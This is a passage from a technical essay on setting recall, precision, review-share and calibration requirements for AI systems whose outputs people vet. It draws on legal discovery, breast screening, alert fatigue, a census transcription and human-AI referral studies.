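| Tool | Recall | Precision | Review share | F1 | Fβ with β² | Fβ with plain β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 100% | 50% | 20% | 66.7% | 99.0% | 91.7% |
| Narrow | 90% | 70% | 12.9% | 78.8% | 89.7% | 87.7% |
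| Flags everything | 100% | 10% | 100% | 18.2% | 91.8% | 55.0% |

The broad tool does better on both weighted scores. But on the squared version, the tool that flags everything also scores higher than the narrow one, even though flagging everything saves no work. Neither version accounts for harm, since β reflects only the effort of finding an item by hand. A requirement is clearer if it sets a minimum recall and a maximum review share, and uses F scores only to rank the tools that meet both.

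### From reviewers' capacity to a requirement

Suppose an insurer wants to find the fraudulent claims among 50,000 a month. Its team could set the requirement as follows:

1. Measure the base rate on a random sample of claims that experts have labelled. Here it is 1%, or about 500 claims a month.
2. Ask the people who will vet the output how much they can bear. They say 10,000 claims a month, or 20% of the input.
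3. Compute the minimum precision, which is 5% for a recall of 100%.
4. Tune the tool for the highest recall it can reach within that limit.
5. Have the reviewers vet its output for a labelled set of claims, and measure the recall after vetting and the time they take. Compare both with what people achieve by hand, including humanly achievable recall.

Berry (2022), in the slides *Evaluation of Tools for Hairy RE Tasks*, urges evaluators to gather all the data they can during the evaluation, because nobody can reconstruct it later. The figures to work out include the time it takes to judge an item by hand, to find a relevant item, and to vet an item in the tool's output.

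The base rate is the least certain number in this procedure. If the experts label 1,000 claims and find 10 fraudulent ones, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. If it is 0.5%, and the tool still finds every fraudulent claim and wrongly flags the same share of honest ones, its precision falls from 5% to 2.6%, but the review share falls only from 20% to 19.6%. The tool would then fail a contract requirement of at least 5% precision, even though the reviewers have slightly less to do than planned. It is safer to make the review share the binding limit and treat the minimum precision as a figure for the developers.

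### Relevant items lost in vetting

Recall after vetting is the tool's recall multiplied by the share of its correct flags that reviewers keep. That share can be low. Grossman and Cormack cite an earlier study of theirs in which human document reviewers averaged 59% recall, ranging from 25% to 80%. If such reviewers vetted the output of a tool with 90% recall, the process would find only about 53% of the relevant documents. Part of this loss comes from disagreement about what counts as relevant. When two equally competent teams review the same documents, each marks as relevant at most about 70% of the documents that the other does.

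Specialists reading medical images also dismiss correct flags. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that second readers missed 45 cancers, 13 of which the AI had flagged. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, pairs of readers overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly recommended recalling the patient. Of these cancers, 13 were found at that screening, 28 before the next round and 52 at the next round.

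The readers had some reason for these decisions. Experts had recorded the cancer's location in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of those 84 the AI had not marked it correctly. A reader who checks the spot the AI marked and finds healthy tissue will naturally dismiss the flag. A requirement for such a tool should therefore count a flag as correct only if it marks the right place.

Vetting may not even raise precision. Dekhtyar and colleagues observed that people who vetted proposed links between software documents tended to lower both recall and precision (cited in slides by Berry, Gacitua and colleagues, 2012, in *Requirements Engineering RD is Unstoppable*).

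Reviewers mistakenly reject some true finds, which limits how much precision is worth trading for recall. The narrow tool finds 90% of relevant items, so if reviewers keep 95% of those, its recall after vetting is 85.5%. The broad tool finds every relevant item, but its recall after vetting is higher only if reviewers keep more than 85.5% of those items while working through a longer list with more false alarms.

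### Recall targets in legal discovery

In US lawsuits, each side must hand over the relevant documents that the other requests. The Sedona Conference's *TAR Case Law Primer, Second Edition* (2023) collects court decisions on the use of machine learning to find them. In one case, *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems*, the defendant reached a recall of 68.5%, but the plaintiff insisted on 75% to 85%. The defendant then reached 85%, and the court refused to order more. By then the review had cost $600,000, and only 3.3% of the 322,000 documents had proved relevant. The court later made the plaintiff pay 80% of the costs of the machine-assisted review.

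In a price-fixing case about diisocyanates, a group of industrial chemicals, the parties described recall of 70% to 80% as generally acceptable, and the defendants reached 74% to 89%. The court's special master found this reasonable but still told some defendants to continue reviewing, because 15% and 19% of the documents in their latest batches were relevant. They had to continue at least until that share fell to 10% and the newly found documents added little of value. This rule uses the precision of the latest batch, which is a more direct measure than overall recall of whether further reading is worthwhile.

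Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, argue that no fixed recall, such as 75% or 80%, makes a review complete. The right target depends on the stakes, so a patent dispute over core technical documents may warrant a different one from a routine employment case. Grossman and Cormack argue that "70% recall" means little unless the reader knows which stage of the process it describes and whose judgement of relevance it is based on.

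Reviewers can't judge recall from the output, because they see the tool's false alarms but not the relevant documents it missed. In a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron, which Grossman and Cormack describe, lawyers and paralegals searched until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found 20% on average. Because 79% of what they retrieved was relevant, they saw little sign that they had missed so much. To check recall, people must read a random sample of the documents that the tool did not flag.

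A lawsuit over airline tickets shows what happens when the parties set a numerical requirement only for recall. They agreed on a minimum recall of 75%, but asked only for "a reasonable level of precision". One airline reported a recall of 85% and a precision of 58%, but the true figures were 97.4% and 16.7%. By Berry's formula, the plaintiffs had to read about four times as many documents as the reported figures implied. About 600,000 of the 3.5 million documents were relevant. The plaintiffs' 70 reviewing attorneys could not finish in time, and the court extended the deadline.

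### A field comparison of zealous and restrained recommendations

Reviewers sometimes search the whole input themselves and use the model's output as a starting point. High recall can help here too, if adding a missed item takes longer than removing a false one. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2023) tested this on video anonymization. Annotators had to draw a box around every face in 30-second videos so that software could blur the faces. A face missed in a single frame can reveal who someone is, so annotators had to check all 900 frames of each video.

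The researchers divided 78 professional annotators into three groups of 26, which all worked on the same 24 videos. One group had no AI help, and the other two started with boxes from the same face detector. The second group's "restrained" AI kept only detections with a confidence of at least 0.8, while the third group's "zealous" AI kept detections with a confidence as low as 0.01. Annotation took 3,466 hours in total.

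| Group | F1 of the AI alone | F1 after review | Hours per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 94.5% | 1.05 |
| Restrained AI | 93.4% | 96.9% | 0.91 |
| Zealous AI | 90.9% | 96.8% | 0.73 |

The zealous AI had a lower F1 score on its own, but the annotators who used it took 20% less time than those who used the restrained AI and had significantly higher recall. An annotator could delete a falsely detected face from a whole video with two clicks, but adding a missed face could mean drawing and adjusting boxes over many frames. In the easiest videos, with about one face at a time, the two groups' times did not differ significantly.

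All three groups then annotated 12 more videos without AI. The group that had worked with the restrained AI was now slower than both other groups and had lower recall than the group that had worked with the zealous AI. Xu and colleagues suggest that people in the restrained AI's group had come to accept its incomplete boxes as good enough.

The two AIs differed in their tracking software as well as their thresholds. The researchers had built the zealous AI's tracker for human reviewers after watching annotators at work, and it removed duplicate boxes and very short tracks. The restrained AI used a standard tracker designed to run without people. Some of the advantage may come from the better design of the zealous AI's tracker. The zealous AI was also fairly precise, since an F1 of 90.9% requires a precision of at least 83%. The experiment therefore supports a moderate shift towards recall,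 but does not show that people stay careful when 19 of every 20 flags are false.

### What false alarms do to attention

Most evidence on very imprecise systems comes from alerts, which often interrupt people who are busy with something else. People can become less responsive when they receive too many alerts that need no action, which is called alert fatigue. Respondents in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* described how this develops. Safety leaders worried more about a missing alert than a superfluous one, so the hospital's systems produced many alerts. Clinicians stopped trusting the alerts and overrode most of them, whether or not they were appropriate.

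*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates of 49% to 96% for warnings about drug interactions. It also describes a medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts.

A high override rate doesn't prove alert fatigue. If 92% of alerts are insignificant, a perfectly attentive doctor will override about 92% of all alerts. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may also reflect a duplicate message or a sound clinical decision. A requirement should therefore limit the share of important alerts that people override. Measuring that share requires reviewing the cases later.

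The evidence that the volume of alerts itself makes people less careful is suggestive but weak. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who got fewer than 10. That study relied partly on self-reports and did not follow the nurses over time. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that each additional alert made an override more likely. But the alerts also appeared for refills, when the doctor may already have known that the patient tolerated the drug.

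Staff sometimes switch alarms off, and the monitor's recall then no longer matters. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerts, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. In some of these studies, nurses disabled or avoided alarms because earlier experience had left them exhausted.

In computer security, real attacks are so rare that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, recorded 15,060 alerts in one week from just one of a company's security tools. They propose ranking alerts by risk, so that analysts can work down the list until their time runs out. On eight datasets, their ranking placed a random true alert above a random false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72%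 for ranking by severity alone. The requirement can then specify the recall within the alerts that analysts reach, such as the first 500 each day. The test used recorded alerts, involved no analysts, and assumed that every alert takes equally long to judge.

A requirement can also limit the effects of overload directly. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines two suitable measures: the share of alerts that nobody decides on, and the drop in analysts' accuracy over a shift.

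### When recall should not come first

Berry's argument applies when someone has to do the task anyway, has enough time to do it well, and is looking for something rare. Vetting even a long list of flagged items is then much better than searching the whole input by hand. People who ignore an alert usually have no such search to fall back on, so they may do nothing.

Putting recall first makes no sense if nobody has time to check what the model flags, as with the stop-sign detector in a self-driving car. It also saves little work when relevant items are common. If half the items are relevant, a person must still check half the input with a perfect tool, and three quarters of it with a tool that has full recall and 67% precision.

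High recall may also not be enough. *The case for dumb requirements engineering tools* (2012) argues that for some tasks a tool with less than 100% recall is no help, and that people may be better off working by hand. Someone who needs every item would still have to search the whole input for those the tool missed. Berry's later standard of humanly achievable recall is more lenient because people miss items too.

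False alarms can also do too much harm even when people have time to check them. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* pools results for a commercial program that scores breast X-rays. Raising the threshold for a flag from 3 to 9 cut false positives from about 7,180 to 1,080 per 10,000 examinations, but raised missed cancers from about 2 to 12. About 600 fewer women were falsely flagged for each additional cancer missed. The lower threshold may be worthwhile if a radiologist looks again at each flagged X-ray, but hardly if each flagged woman has to come back for further tests.

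A screening process can separate flags that lead only to a second look from those that lead to a recall. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a "safety net" prompted radiologists to reconsider examinations that the AI flagged as suspicious. Radiologists saw this prompt in 2,233 of 260,739 examinations and accepted it in 1,077. Of these 1,077 women, 541 were recalled and 204 had cancer. Precision was about 9% for the prompts, which required only a second look, and 38% for the recalls. A requirement for such a process can therefore allow low precision for the prompts and set a much higher minimum for the recalls.

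## Systems in which a person handles only the uncertain cases

Reviewers who check everything a model flags spend much of their time on items it flagged with high confidence. A referral system spares them this work by passing only the uncertain cases to a person, but it leaves the model's confident errors unreviewed. Performance requirements for such a system therefore have to cover the model's confidence as well as its accuracy.

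### Two thresholds

Muric and Minton (2026) describe the usual arrangement in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*. A model gives each case a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the answer is yes. Suppose an insurer's model scores how likely each claim is to be valid. The system pays claims that score 0.95 or more and refuses those below 0.10, if the law allows automatic refusals. A claims handler decides the rest.

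If the scores are calibrated, the insurer can predict from the scores alone how many automatic decisions will be wrong. A claim with a score of 0.97 has a 3% chance of being invalid, so paying 100 such claims will produce about three wrong payments. Adding up this chance for every claim paid automatically gives the expected number of wrong payments. Adding up the scores of the claims refused automatically gives the expected number of wrong refusals. Moving the thresholds further apart reduces both numbers but sends more claims to the handlers.

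The final error rate is a weighted average of two error rates. If r is the review share, s the error rate among the outputs that stand, and t the share of referred cases that people get wrong, then

final error rate = (1 − r)s + rt.

Even perfect reviewers can't bring this below (1 − r)s.

When every error counts equally, review does the most good on cases that score near 0.5. A perfect reviewer removes a 50% chance of error from a case that scores 0.5, but only a 10% chance from one that scores 0.9. If the target is the F1 score instead, the best cut-off between yes and no is half the highest F1 the model can reach. If the highest F1 is 80%, the cut-off is 0.40, and the cases most worth reviewing score around 0.40. The choice of cases should also reflect how much harm each kind of error does. If a wrong payment costs the insurer far more than a wrong refusal, the insurer should raise the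 upper threshold and leave the lower one unchanged.

Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 cases under 900 pairs of thresholds. In their main simulation, half the scores cluster near 0 and half near 1. With a review share of 20%, the best F1 was about 93%, compared with about 88% for the same scores without review. The table below gives the final error rates for scores of this kind. The middle column assumes perfect reviewers, as Muric and Minton do, and the last column assumes that reviewers get 10% of the referred cases wrong.

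| Review share | Final error rate, perfect reviewers | Final error rate, reviewers wrong in 10% of referred cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| 10% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| 40% | 4.1% | 8.1% |
| 60% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| 100% | 0% | 10.0% |

With perfect reviewers, more review always reduces error, but by less and less. Reviewing the first 10% of cases removes 2.8 percentage points of error. Once the review share has reached 40%, removing another 2.8 points takes more than twice as many cases. With imperfect reviewers, the error rate stops falling when about half of the cases are reviewed. Beyond that point, the model is wrong in fewer than 10% of the additional cases, so people make more errors on them than the model would. Muric and Minton assume perfect reviewers to isolate the effect of the thresholds. Anyone who uses a curve based on that assumption to set a review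 share needs to add the reviewers' own errors first.

### A census with three requirements

Norway's 1950 census was the last that clerks there added up by hand. They wrote a three-digit code for each person's occupation on the forms, usually in red pencil. Pedersen, Holsbø and colleagues (2021) describe in *Lessons learned developing and using a machine learning model* how they transcribed 2.3 million of these codes. They set three requirements:

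1. The automatic transcription should be about as accurate as a person, which they took to be 97%.
2. Fewer than 100,000 images, or 4.3%, should need manual work.
3. The share of people with each occupation code should match the share in the training data, which they assumed to be representative of the whole census.

The first two requirements conflict, because raising the confidence threshold improves accuracy but sends more images to a person for review. The third guards against systematic errors, which matter to historians even when they are few. If a model reads a rare code as a common one, it could erase a small occupation from the record without much effect on overall accuracy.

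The third requirement exposed a failure that the others had not. An early model did well on accuracy and manual work when the team tested it on a 2% sample that Norway's statistics office had drawn decades earlier. But on the full census, it produced too many of some common codes and too few of more than half the rare ones. The team suspected that the sample's images differed from the rest of the census, so it trained a second model to tell them apart. That model reached an F1 of 86% to 88%, although people could see no difference. The researchers think the sample pages were worn from frequent use. They labelled 30,000 images drawn at random from the full census and switched to a different kind of model.

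Pedersen and colleagues chose the threshold by plotting the error rate against the number of images that people would have to check, rather than by assuming that the model's confidence was calibrated. They found that the benefit of checking more images diminished beyond 3% to 4% of images. They set the threshold at 0.65, which sent 68,000 images (2.9%) to people and gave an estimated accuracy of 97%.

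By the researchers' figures, people saw fewer than four in ten of the model's errors. The model misread 131 of 3,000 test images, or 4.4%, which corresponds to about 101,000 errors in the full set. The researchers estimated that it had misread about 38,000 of the referred images and read the other 30,000 correctly. The system still met the requirement because the errors that remained came to less than 3% of all codes.

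The final distribution matched except for the rarest codes, which together make up about 0.5% of the data. Some were so rare that they never appeared in the training images. A matching distribution doesn't prove that individual codes are right, since errors in opposite directions cancel out. Comparing distributions is a useful check because it doesn't require correct answers for the full dataset, but it works only alongside an accuracy test on a labelled random sample.

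### Confidence as a requirement of its own

Muric and Minton also applied their method to a working system that decides whether two records describe the same thing. They estimate an F1 above 98.5% when fewer than 3% of the pairs are referred to a person. But they had no correct answers for these pairs, so they calculated the F1 from the model's own scores, assuming those scores were calibrated. If the model is overconfident, the true F1 is lower, and the calculation can't show this.

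The same thing can happen in everyday use. Suppose an insurer accepts outputs without review if their confidence is at least 95%, and expects no more than 5% of them to be wrong. If 12% are wrong, the share of claims sent for review is still as planned, and the handlers don't notice the errors because they never see these claims. The requirement therefore needs a separate limit on calibration error, and someone has to check it on a random sample of the accepted outputs.

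Engineers can often correct poor calibration if they have enough labelled cases. They group past outputs by score, work out the share of each group that was right, and use that share as the group's new confidence score. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) used 200 groups to do this for a fact-checking experiment. The correction works only while new cases resemble the old ones, so engineers must repeat it when the cases change.

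For referral to work, wrong outputs must tend to have lower confidence than correct ones, which calibration alone does not ensure. A model that is right in 90% of cases and assigns 90% confidence to every output is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot show which outputs are wrong. A common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that the confidence is useless for referral, and 1 means that every correct output has higher confidence than every wrong one.

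*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how much of a system's output people would still have to inspect. The study gave four language models six document tasks from financial services, such as extracting fees from a fund's terms or screening names against a list. It used three setups. In the first, the model only did the task. In the second, it also had to cite its source and state its confidence. In the third, it then reread its answers against the source and corrected them.

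Ahuja assumed that reviewers start with the answers with the lowest confidence and stop when no more than 1% of all answers are still wrong. Reviewers can't know in advance when they will reach that point, so Ahuja set the stopping point using half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

| Setup | Accuracy | Confidence measure | Share to inspect | Errors stayed within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
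| Plain | 96.2% | none | 100% | 20 of 20 combinations |
| With sources and confidence | 94.8% | 0.63 | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| With rereading as well | 94.8% | 0.65 | 44% | 16 of 20 |

The plain setup was slightly more accurate than the others, but people would have to inspect everything it produced because they had no way to choose which answers to check. Stating a confidence halved the review work, even though the confidence was only a weak guide to errors. Rereading took nearly twice as long as stating a confidence and saved little more work. If reviewers had known which answers were wrong, they would still have needed to inspect 47% of its output to stay within the limit, so part of the apparent saving probably came from skipping answers that needed checking.

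Averages over several tasks can hide a failure in one of them. One model answered 92.7% of all items correctly but only 31.9% of those in a reconciliation task. The task was to decide whether an account's closing balance follows from its opening balance and a list of transactions, and to give the discrepancy if it does not. The model did about as well as chance on the yes-or-no question and worse on the amount. If an insurer used the 92.7% figure to set one threshold for all its documents, it would accept many wrong reconciliations. Accuracy and calibration limits therefore have to apply to each kind of case separately.

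Ahuja's percentages are less certain than the general pattern. The study was small, and most of its documents were synthetic and therefore tidier than real ones. It also involved no reviewers, so the percentages were calculated as if people correct every error they inspect.

### Reviewers who get worse under load

A review share that is acceptable on average can still overwhelm people in a busy hour. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) model the reviewer's accuracy as dependent on the number of cases they receive. For each possible number of referrals, their method compares the expected loss if the automation decides a case with the expected loss if a person with that workload decides it. It selects the cases where referral to a person reduces the expected loss most, then picks the number of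 referrals with the lowest total loss.

An engineer using the method has to know how often reviewers find real targets and raise false alarms at each workload. Kaza and colleagues measured this with a simulated radar screen. Participants had two minutes to classify 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects as hostile or not, following written rules. A person who applied the rules without mistakes would identify 87% of hostile objects and wrongly flag 4.6% of the others. The automation, which used simpler rules, identified 81% and wrongly flagged 18%.

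The results roughly fit a simple account in which people classify ten objects in two minutes and the rest are classified by coin flip. With 15 objects, they would identify about 75% of the hostile ones and wrongly flag about 20% of the others. Both figures are worse than the automation's, so a team would do better to refer no objects than to refer 15.

In a second experiment, participants received either seven randomly chosen objects per round or the objects the method selected, usually no more than nine. The method's choices led to significantly lower costs, but random choice is a weak baseline. The researchers also excluded anyone who finished less than 55% of the objects, which removed 10 of the 28 participants from the first experiment and one of 15 from the second. Those participants coped worst with the load, so the decline among ordinary reviewers may be steeper.

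A requirement should limit the number of cases referred to each person per hour and specify the accuracy reviewers must reach at that limit. In simulations by Kaza and colleagues, sending people the same number of cases each round worked almost as well as letting the number vary. An organization can therefore give its reviewers a steady quota with little loss of performance, provided it always refers the cases where they help most.

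People may not need to handle all of a referred case either. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) predicted the scores that reviewers gave 3,408 conference papers. Language models assessed ten aspects of each paper, such as its originality and its evidence. Adding human judgements on three aspects made the predictions almost as accurate as adding them on all ten. Human judgements helped most on aspects where they varied in ways that the models' judgements did not track and that affected the final score. The evidence is indirect, because a language model extracted the human judgements from existing reviews, and reviewers were not asked for them directly.

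### Where accuracy counts

In many systems the person decides every case and the model only advises, but the model's confidence still divides the cases into two groups. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) analyses a person who either accepts the advice or ignores it and solves the case alone. A correct decision earns 1 point and a mistake loses β points. Solving a case alone also deducts k points for time and effort, and the person then gets it right with probability a.

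If the model's confidence is c and the person takes it at face value, the two choices are worth, on average,

accepting: c − (1 − c)β

solving alone: a − (1 − a)β − k.

The person should accept when the first is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

c ≥ a − k/(1 + β).

The threshold is 0.75 when the person is always right (a = 1), their effort subtracts half a point (k = 0.5) and a mistake subtracts one point (β = 1). If the person is right only 80% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.55. If the person is always right but a mistake subtracts five points, it rises to about 0.92.

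When the model's confidence is below the threshold, the person ignores its advice, so its accuracy on those cases doesn't affect the result. A developer can therefore accept lower accuracy on these cases if that makes the model both confident and correct on more cases.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases above the threshold | 600 | 750 |
| Model's errors among them | 30 | 30 |
| Cases the person solves | 400 | 250 |
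| Model's errors among them | 120 | 125 |
| Model's accuracy | 85.0% | 84.5% |
| Final errors | 30 | 30 |
| Points earned by the pair | 740 | 815 |

Model B is less accurate than model A, but it and the person together make the same number of final errors, and the person has 150 fewer cases to solve. A requirement based only on overall accuracy would favor model A.

Bansal and colleagues tried to train such models directly by taking models trained for accuracy and retraining them to maximize the pair's expected points, or expected utility. They tested two types of model on each of six datasets, two artificial and four real, with the real ones covering credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital. Expected utility rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons, but realised utility, the points the pair would actually have earned on the test cases, fell in 9. The table shows three of the results for the simpler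 type of model.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Expected utility | Realised utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial example | 85.8% → 69.3% | 0.524 → 0.626 | 0.593 → 0.654 |
| Deaths in hospital | 88.1% → 87.7% | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |
| Credit risk (FICO) | 72.9% → 48.2% | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |

The two measures differ because expected utility depends on how much confidence the model placed in the correct answer, while realised utility depends only on whether the accepted answers were correct. In the credit case, retraining produced a model that was never confident enough for its advice to be accepted, so the person solved every case alone, which earns exactly 0.5 points per case. That looked like an improvement on the original model's expected utility of 0.487, but the pair's realised utility with that model had been 0.575.

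The training procedure explained only part of the mismatch. When Bansal and colleagues searched exhaustively for the best model on simplified versions of the data, the mismatch remained. When they searched instead for the highest realised utility, they found models that beat the most accurate one on four of six datasets, by 0.005 to 0.068 points per case. A less accurate model can therefore serve the pair better, but the gains are often small and standard training does not reliably find them. Anyone who wants to accept lower overall accuracy should first show a gain in realised results.

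All these results come from calculations with a simulated person who always follows the rule. Bansal and colleagues warn that the rule can be dangerous in practice, because a confident model may fail in ways nobody foresaw.

### Advice that switches between agreeing and complementing

People don't decide whether to accept advice by a threshold alone, and they may stop listening to a model that keeps contradicting them when they feel sure. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models this behaviour with a simulated person who ignores the AI when confident. When unsure, the person follows its advice with a probability equal to the share of their confident cases on which the AI has agreed with them.

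This creates a conflict in training a single AI. It must be right where the person is unsure, so that its advice is useful, and agree with them where they are confident, so that they listen to it. Amin, Yin and Khanna therefore train two models, one to imitate people's judgements on cases they feel sure about and one to be right on cases they find hard. For each new case, the system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident, so it doesn't need to measure the person's confidence.

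The test used photographs of five kinds of everyday object, which people usually recognise, and five dog breeds, which people often confuse. It simulated the human decisions from about 4,600 real answers to 500 of the images.

| AI | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the simulated pair |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained only for the hard cases | 61.0% | 70.0% |
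| One model trained for the pair | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models with switching | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The second and third rows support Bansal's point, since both models were less accurate than the first but each formed a slightly more accurate pair with the person. The last row is harder to interpret because the switching system was much more accurate on its own than the other models, so its better result may not come from winning people's trust. It was also more accurate alone than with the person, who reached 65.1% without help. Where the law and the stakes allow automation, these figures are a reason to leave the person out.

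Where a person must decide, an AI trained to agree with confident people will also agree with them when they are confidently wrong. The simulation doesn't capture this drawback, because the simulated person ignores all advice when confident. Real reviewers sometimes change their minds, so a requirement for such a system would need a separate catch rate for errors that people make with confidence.

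### What people add on the uncertain cases

The best experimental test of referral comes from Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, who measured how people respond to advice at every level of confidence and used the results to design a system. In 2024 they asked 1,501 members of the US public to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements, could search the web and earned a bonus for correct answers. Next to each statement, participants saw a calibrated probability that it was true, which came from OpenAI's GPT-4o without web access.

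People with this advice were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone at 73.3%. But which did better depended on how confident the AI was. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, its answer was no better than a coin flip, and people got 62% right. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better to adopt its answer. They also spent less time on these statements. The best design is therefore to automate the confident cases and give people those between 33% and 69%.

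This contradicts Bansal's model, in which a rational person always accepts advice that is confident enough. Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of the lost accuracy to people's overconfidence in their own findings. They estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. An earlier study of radiologists found the opposite, so the cause may differ between amateurs and professionals.

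In a second experiment, about 2,000 other people each judged 40 statements under five different designs.

| Design | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without advice | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability for each case | 74.7% |
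| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

Automating the confident cases and leaving the uncertain ones to people captured nearly all the available gain. Also showing people the AI's probability added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. The small effect makes sense because a probability near 50% carries little information. Even a statistical method that combined people's answers with the AI's in the best way reached only 75.3%. Leaving only the uncertain cases to people also cut the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20, since they no longer saw the confident ones.

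Reviewers handled a little under half of the statements and got only about 64% of them right, so they made roughly two thirds of the remaining errors. In such a system, better reviewers or more time per case could improve the result more than a small gain in the model's accuracy on cases where it is confident. Reviewers' accuracy has to be measured on the referred cases, which are harder than average.

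An organization can copy the procedure by recording how often reviewers are right at each level of the AI's confidence, comparing this with how often the AI is right at the same level, and automating only where the AI does better. The procedure assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. This assumption held well enough here, since predictions based on the first experiment were within 1.6 points of the actual accuracy for all five designs. The predictions were least accurate for people without advice, probably because statements that are easy for the AI also tend to be a little easier for people.

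Under the same assumption, researchers can estimate the effect of a better model without another experiment. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model at the time, and gave it web access. The new model was right on 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. The share of statements that the best design leaves to people fell from 45.5% to 13.9%, and its advantage over full automation fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. Most of the statements left to people were now close to the thresholds, where people do hardly better than the AI.

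With GPT-4o, having people decide every statement with the AI's advice would have been slightly more accurate than full automation on the same sample, at 74.1% against 73.3%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it would be less accurate, at 83.0% against 86.4%. Requiring a person to decide every case can therefore change from a small benefit to a loss of more than three percentage points when the model improves. These predictions are for paid amateurs who spend under a minute on a statement, and they assume that people would treat the new model's advice as they treated the old model's. Professional fact-checkers might improve accuracy more. But any organization that set its thresholds for an older model needs to recalculate them for the new one, because its reviewers may now lower accuracy on some of the cases it still refers to them.

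## Why a more accurate model can lead to less checking

A more accurate model can make reviewers less careful. Someone who checks every insurance claim will find an error in about one of every seven if the model gets 15% wrong, but in only about one of every hundred if it gets 1% wrong. Each check takes as long as before but rarely finds an error, so reviewers may start approving claims at a glance and miss the remaining errors.

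The table shows how this could affect the final result for 1,000 cases. The catch rates are invented, and reviewers are assumed to make no wrong overrides.

| Model's errors | Catch rate | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 60% | 60 |
| 100 | 20% | 80 |
| 50 | 0% | 50 |

The model with 100 errors is a third better than the one with 150, but reviewers let through 80% of its errors instead of 40%, so the result gets worse. If the catch rate had fallen only to 40%, the result would have stayed at 60. In general, replacing a model with error rate p₁ and catch rate q₁ makes the result worse only if

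p₂(1 − q₂) > p₁(1 − q₁).

A more accurate model makes the final result worse only if checking falls faster than errors do. An organization that now ends up with 60 errors per 1,000 after review can safely switch to any model that makes fewer than 60 on its own, because the result would improve even if reviewers stopped checking. Only models that make between 60 and 150 errors could make the result worse.

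As in the breast-screening example, the catch rate can also fall even when reviewers try just as hard, because the errors that a better model still makes may be harder to catch. It matters whether the cause is reduced effort or harder errors, because an organization can influence effort more easily.

### When checking is worth the effort

In 2020 the economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans studied this loss of effort as a problem of incentives, modelling an organization that must decide whether a person or an AI has the final say. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) describes the four kinds of AI they distinguish. When the AI decides, it may be good enough to replace people, or it may be "unreliable" and work best if it errs often enough to keep people alert. When a person decides, the AI may support their work, or it may be "antagonistic" and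 recommend things the person dislikes. Hiring managers who favor people like themselves, for example, might read every application to find arguments against an unbiased AI. In the economists' model, improving the AI sometimes hurts the firm because people put in less effort.

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, gives a simpler model of the same problem. A recruiter must decide whether a job candidate is good. A machine gives each candidate a score s between 0 and 1, and its precision is a number a, which is at least 1. Scores follow the density a·sᵃ⁻¹ for good candidates and a(1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹ for the others. At a = 1 the score is pure noise. As a grows, good candidates score ever closer to 1 and the others ever closer to 0. If half the candidates are good, the probability that a candidate with score s is good (the posterior) is

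P = sᵃ⁻¹ / (sᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹).

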